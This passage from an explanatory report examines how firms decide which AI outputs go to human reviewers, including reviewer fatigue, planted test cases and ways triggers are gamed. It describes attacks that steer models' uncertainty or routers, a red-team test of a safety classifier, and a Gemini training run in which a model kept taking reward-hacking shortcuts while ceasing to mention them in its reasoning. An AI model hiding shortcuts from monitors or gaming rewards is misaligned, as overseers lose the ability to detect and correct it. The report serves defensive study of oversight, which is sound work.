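where ℓ is the number of cases reviewed so far and C is how many the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 cases, then loses two percentage points with each further case until reaching 20% at the 65th.

Suppose this reviewer gets 40 cases in random order, ten of them wrong, and catches an average of 94% of the mistakes, or 9.4. The firm then lowers its threshold, which adds 40 cases with only one mistake among them. If it shuffles all 80 together, the average detection rate falls to 64.5% and the reviewer catches 7.1 of the 11 mistakes. If it puts the new cases at the end, the reviewer catches about 9.8. In this model, extra reviews do harm only when they come before riskier cases, so a firm can avoid the problem by putting the likeliest mistakes first.

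Turan's simulation used 125 actions by coding agents. With C at 25, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when the reviewer was sent all of them. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The drop among Anthropic's testers was in the same direction, but they missed most dangerous commands even when fresh, whereas the simulated reviewer starts out perfect.

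The paper also measures how far reviewers agree about which actions are risky, but these reviewers weren't people either. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. The measure of agreement was Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. It came to 0.52. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, that corresponds to 71%. The pragmatic role called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45.

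Turan chose many of the actions because they were hard to judge, and human developers might agree more or less than these roles did. But if a firm's reviewers differ this much, some of their apparent mistakes reflect differences in how much risk they will accept. The firm would need to write down what counts as acceptable before it could measure anyone's accuracy.

### Are unfamiliar cases hard for people too?

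A model's hard cases may be just as hard for people. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) by asking 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model was unsure about all 80 photographs and had classified half of them wrongly.

When people couldn't see the model's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance. Earlier volunteers had been about 96% accurate on a broader set of these photographs. They were different people, but a firm that relied on their average would have greatly overestimated how much review could add on the difficult cases.

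A photograph of a distant animal in long grass may not contain enough information for anyone to identify it, but rare facts seem to be easy for people who have the right source. In Kandpal and colleagues' study, people who had the relevant Wikipedia text did well on them. So thin training data doesn't by itself make a case hard for people, because the difficulty depends on whether the reviewer can find out what the model didn't learn.

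How well people check also depends on how well they know the subject. Some of the developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed trusted agents more when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". If a firm sends cases to whoever is free, it may get approvals from people who don't know the subject well enough to spot mistakes.

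None of these experiments directly tests the training-coverage view. The wildlife photographs were cases where the model had low confidence, which are not necessarily cases unlike its training data.

### Telling reviewers why they got a case

Bondi and colleagues also varied what people knew about the model. Some photographs came with a message that the model had deferred, some with its guess, some with both and some with neither. The averages they report imply these accuracies:

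| | Model's guess hidden | Model's guess shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not told that the model deferred | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People were more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and looked more closely. Seeing the model's guess made them less accurate overall. Compared with no message, the guess alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model on the photographs it got right, so a correct guess had less room to help.

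The same kind of message had a worse effect on doctors and other clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of them, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all of a model's predictions. The other group saw some of the predictions and, in place of the rest, the message "the model defers to you". The system withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones.

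These are the results for the conditions where the system identified a prediction as potentially harmful:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions stopped them from causing unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. When the model reported nothing about a condition, some may have assumed that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that this didn't follow. The conditions that the model did report may also have drawn their attention away from the others.

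With AI, clinicians who had never used such tools in their practice missed 13 percentage points more of the needed treatments than they did without it. For clinicians who had used such tools, the increase was 2 points. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether that difference was statistically significant, and the group that had used the tools included more physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may also have had some effect.

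The two experiments are compatible. In the wildlife study, the model left the whole question to people. In the clinical study, it answered part of the question and left the rest blank, and people inferred something from the blanks. A firm could reasonably tell reviewers that the model was unsure, but it should be wary of showing them a partly completed answer. Where possible, reviewers should form their own view before they see the model's.

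Neither study gave people a specific reason, such as "the model had little training data on this subject". Such a reason might help a reviewer find the right source, but it might also lead them to distrust a correct answer or to check less carefully when a case has no warning.

### Planted test cases

A firm can measure its reviewers' detection rate by slipping cases with known mistakes into their normal work and counting how many they catch. Other fields already do this. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens. Clinical laboratories in the US must test samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for AI companies, and say that nobody has yet published one for the people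 who check what these companies' automated monitors flag.

Suppose the firm plants five mistakes a day among its 500 daily reviews. Checking them takes reviewers a total of 50 minutes a day. After 20 working days, the reviewers have seen 100 planted mistakes. If they caught 60, the detection rate is 60%, plus or minus about 10 points. That is precise enough to judge the team, but each of the twelve reviewers has seen only about eight planted mistakes, so an individual's rate has a margin of more than 30 points.

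The firm can also divide the error rate from its random audits by this detection rate, to allow for the mistakes that auditors miss.

That correction works only if planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the planted mistakes but only 50% of the real ones. If 2% of outputs contain real mistakes, reviewers find them in 1% of outputs, and dividing by 0.8 gives an estimated error rate of 1.25%, well below the true rate.

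Planted mistakes can easily be too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, ten in each. The first set was so basic that the models quickly reached the maximum score. Making harder errors required removing things, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The test also couldn't measure false alarms, which a firm can do by also planting correct outputs that look suspicious.

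Reid and colleagues suggest using past cases too. Experts first work out the right answer with plenty of time, and the firm then sends the case through the normal queue. Comparing the reviewers' answers with the experts' shows how much reviewers miss under an ordinary workload. Reid and colleagues would also limit each reviewer's workload and track how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they overrule the system. If the workload goes over the limit, the firm should slow the AI system down or add reviewers.

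Reviewers who suspect a test may look harder than usual, so they probably catch a larger share of planted mistakes than of real ones, even when the planted ones are realistic. But the extra care is useful. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were much better at catching silent defects just after a visible failure and in the round after they had seen their results. If those effects hold up, regularly planting mistakes and giving reviewers prompt feedback could improve reviewing as well as measure it.

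## Can the triggers be gamed?

Many people have a reason to change how often a trigger fires. A loan applicant may want the system's approval to stand without human review, and a specialist paid per case may want more cases. Developers who train a model to do well on tests and managers who want a shorter queue can also weaken a trigger without meaning to.

Gaming can let cases that need review go out unread, or flood reviewers with cases that don't need it. Suppose someone sends 250 extra harmless requests, all of which score as highly doubtful, to the firm whose trigger normally puts 72 mistakes among its 500 daily reviews. The extra requests fill half the review pile, and under the normal-curve model the other 250 reviews find only about 45 mistakes.

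The firm would probably notice the flood, because reviewers would see hundreds of harmless cases. If someone instead made 20 harmful outputs look ordinary, the review pile would look the same as on any other day.

### Outsiders who choose the inputs

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can greatly change a neural network's output. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, study what such changes do to a model's uncertainty. For each input x, they define the uncertainty span as the range of values that an attacker can produce with a change δ no larger than a fixed size ε:

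span(x) = [min U(x + δ), max U(x + δ)], over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where U is the model's uncertainty.

An attacker can control whether a person reviews a case only if they can move the model's confidence to either side of the review threshold. Suppose people review every answer with less than 75% confidence. If small changes to the input can move the confidence anywhere between 55% and 97%, the attacker can choose whether the answer gets reviewed. If they can move it only between 60% and 70%, a person will review the answer regardless.

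Some attacks that Ledda and colleagues review change the model's confidence but not its answer, so a user would see nothing wrong. In their example of flooding, an attacker raises a hospital model's uncertainty about every patient, which leads staff to order unnecessary analyses. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the diagnoses.

The usual protection against altered inputs is adversarial training, in which engineers look for the most damaging small change to each training example and train the model on the altered version. It is meant to protect the model's answers, but Ledda and colleagues argue from theory and from tests on image models that it also narrows the uncertainty span. It makes the model less confident in general, so a firm that kept its old threshold would send more cases to people and would have to calibrate again.

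Learning to defer uses a router to choose who decides each case, which gives attackers another target. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, examine attacks that steer a case away from whoever would handle it best or toward a particular person or model. A specialist who charges for each case could profit from having cases steered to them.

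Their defence, SARD, adds a penalty to the router's training loss. For each possible decision-maker, let Δ(x) be the list of gaps between that decision-maker's score and everyone else's. The penalty is

ν × max ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance γ of x.

It is large when a small change to the input could move the scores a lot. The constant ν sets how much this counts compared with routing unaltered cases well.

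Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a router that nearly minimises a worst-case training loss also makes nearly the best worst-case decisions available to routers of its type. The guarantee covers only changes smaller than γ. It also assumes that the change affects the router but not the answers of the model or the experts, so the firm has to protect its model separately. The loss in the proof is hard to minimise, so SARD minimises a smoother one that is always at least as high. Even if training minimises the smoother loss perfectly, the loss in the proof can stay above its minimum.

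They tested SARD on CIFAR-100 photographs with a small network and three simulated experts, one of whom knew only a few kinds of object. The attacker knew which expert was weak. The table gives the share of final answers that were right:

| | Ordinary router | SARD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack steers cases away from the best choice | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack steers cases to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

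When nobody is attacking, SARD is 5.8 points less accurate than the ordinary router. If a share q of cases comes under the attack in the middle row, the ordinary router's accuracy is 72.8 − 55.6q and SARD's is 67.0 − 17.2q. The two are equal when q is about 15%, so a firm that expects a smaller share would get more right answers from the ordinary router. It might still prefer SARD, because attackers pick cases where they profit from a wrong decision, and those mistakes may cost the firm far more than the average mistake.

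Making the router robust reduced its normal performance much less on the other two tasks. When the system predicted house prices, SARD was as accurate as the ordinary router without an attack. When it located objects in photographs, SARD scored 43.9 without an attack, compared with the ordinary router's 44.4, and 39.0 under attack, compared with 9.7. SARD would be worthwhile on that task even if only 2% of cases were attacked.

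These results may not help much with text. A limit on the size of a change makes sense for pixels, but a customer can rewrite an entire email. For language models, the better evidence comes from hiring people to attack the system. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a safety company, test auto mode's classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo retested it with others it had held back. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the held-back attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

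Using held-out attacks makes this a fair test of whether the improvement generalises. But an attacker who finds an attack in the remaining 7% can use it repeatedly, so the miss rate against a determined attacker could be much higher.

### Grading that rewards guessing

A model can also learn to hide its doubt when nobody is attacking it. The usual grading, which Kalai and colleagues criticise, gives a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. This table compares the average score for answering under that system with the average score when a wrong answer loses three points:

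| Chance that the answer is right | Answer, no penalty | Answer, wrong answers lose 3 points | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a wild guess scores better on average than "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" earns zero, answering is better only when the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). With k = 3 that is 75%, the same confidence a firm needs to skip review when a mistake costs four times as much as a review. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the test instructions, so that the confidence needed to answer is explicit.

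A firm that relies on a model to flag its own uncertainty will get too few escalations if that model was trained with the usual grading. Signals that don't depend on these flags, such as agreement between repeated samples, may be more reliable.

Developers can go further and train the model to state an accurate probability. An obvious way is to penalise it by the Brier score. If an answer's real chance of being right is π and the model states p, the average penalty is

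(p − π)² + π(1 − π),

which is lowest when p equals π. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average penalty of 0.24 if it says 60% and 0.40 if it says 100%.

But the model also chooses the answer, so it can easily game this reward. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, its penalty is zero, which is lower than the average penalty for the honest 60% answer. Adding a point for each right answer fixes this. An honest model's average reward is then π − π(1 − π), or π², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the real chance that it is right.

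All of this requires a grader that has the right answer. If the grader accepts wrong answers that look right, training will make the model confident in them, and those are the answers a firm most needs people to check. A model can also learn to express doubt without learning how much is warranted, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned Qwen model did.

### When training removes the signal

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a trigger can search that text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to take a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for these shortcuts to the written reasoning.

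Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

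Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early in training and the real number grew by the same 26%, to 1,260. It would have mentioned 888 at the start and left 112 unmentioned. By the end it would have mentioned 801 and left 459 unmentioned. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would think the problem had shrunk by a tenth, and someone who counted the words would think it had shrunk by more than half.

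In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

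Something similar would probably happen if developers penalised a model for escalating too often. The model could escalate less by becoming more accurate or by stating higher confidence, and the second is much easier to learn.

Some triggers are easier to game than others. Stated confidence and written reasoning are outputs, so training can change them directly. Training also changes the model's internal activity, which determines the distances between embeddings. Phrase counts come from the training text itself, so no reward can alter them. This is an advantage for the training-coverage view, but phrase counts are a weak guide to mistakes, and an outsider can still influence which phrases are counted by choosing the wording of the input.

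### Users and operators who want fewer interruptions

Users can switch a trigger off if it annoys them. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic also says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything a shell command can. It isn't clear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users with a very broad rule could be either about 24% or 48%.

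The share with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Most of these people were presumably trying to get their work done. Users approved nearly every prompt, so each one usually took time and changed nothing. A trigger that fires too often can protect less than one that fires rarely, because people remove it. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were bypassing the checks altogether.

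Auto mode ignores users' broadest rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier. The classifier is designed never to approve the most serious actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to go ahead with one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A determined user can still do that, but has to decide to do it rather than click out of habit.

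The people who run a review system have incentives too. Suppose the firm judges its review manager on the backlog. The manager can shorten it at once by raising the threshold so that people review only the 250 most doubtful outputs a day instead of 500. Under the normal-curve model, reviewers would then see 45 mistakes a day instead of 72, so 27 more would go out unread. The manager's report would still look better, because the backlog would be smaller and the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong would rise from 14% to 18%, making the trigger look more precise. Neither figure counts the additional mistakes that go out unread.

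Rules based on stakes have the same weakness when the team that produces an output also chooses its tier, because a team with a deadline has an incentive to see its work as low-risk.

A firm can reduce this pressure by having someone else set the thresholds and tiers. It can also report the backlog alongside an estimate of the mistakes that went out unread, so that a manager can't improve one figure by quietly making the other worse.

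### What each defence costs

No defence covers all of these pressures:

| Defence | What it costs | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust training | From almost nothing to 5.8 points of ordinary accuracy in Montreuil and colleagues' tests | Large changes, such as a rewritten email |
| Keeping the trigger out of the training reward | A quick way to discourage bad behaviour that developers can see | Grading that discourages doubt indirectly |
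| Several unlike signals | Fewer reviews for the best signal | Anything that shifts all the signals together |
| Checks independent of the trigger | Reviews of outputs that are mostly fine | Rare harms, and harms that happen before the check |

Training a model to state accurate probabilities puts the trigger into the reward, but it encourages truthful reporting because the model's stated confidence is scored against the right answer. Penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts encourages it to leave them out. Developers may not need to ban all training that affects written reasoning either. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes a framework for working out when such training is unlikely to make the reasoning much harder to read. The company's safety team is also preparing for the possibility that written reasoning stops being useful for monitoring.

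Combining signals can make it easier to flood the reviewers. Suppose a firm reviews a case if either of two independent signals fires. An attacker with a 30% chance of keeping each signal from firing avoids review only 9% of the time. But someone who wants to flood the reviewers needs to set off only one signal, and with a 30% chance of setting off each, they succeed 51% of the time. Requiring both signals to fire makes floods harder but missed cases more common.

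A firm can prevent much of this by giving each signal its own share of the reviews. If novelty gets 100 of the 500, a flood of strange but harmless inputs can use up only those 100. This limit would also have contained the false alarms on harmless Swahili conversations in Feng and colleagues' test, which involved no attacker.

The signals also have to be of different kinds. Hu and Su's made-up conversation lowered coverage even when they averaged the confidence of four models, because it affected all four. A confidence score, a count of training text and a fixed rule about irreversible actions are much less likely to fail together.

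Random audits don't depend on any signal, so nobody can avoid them by changing a score, but they are slow. If 20 harmful outputs a day are disguised among the 9,600 that no person would otherwise see, a daily audit of 100 will include one about every five days. By then roughly 100 will have gone out. If the auditors recognise that output as harmful, the firm will know that its trigger can miss such cases. The firm should also not let anyone it judges on the backlog control the audit, because cutting the audit is another easy way to shorten the queue.
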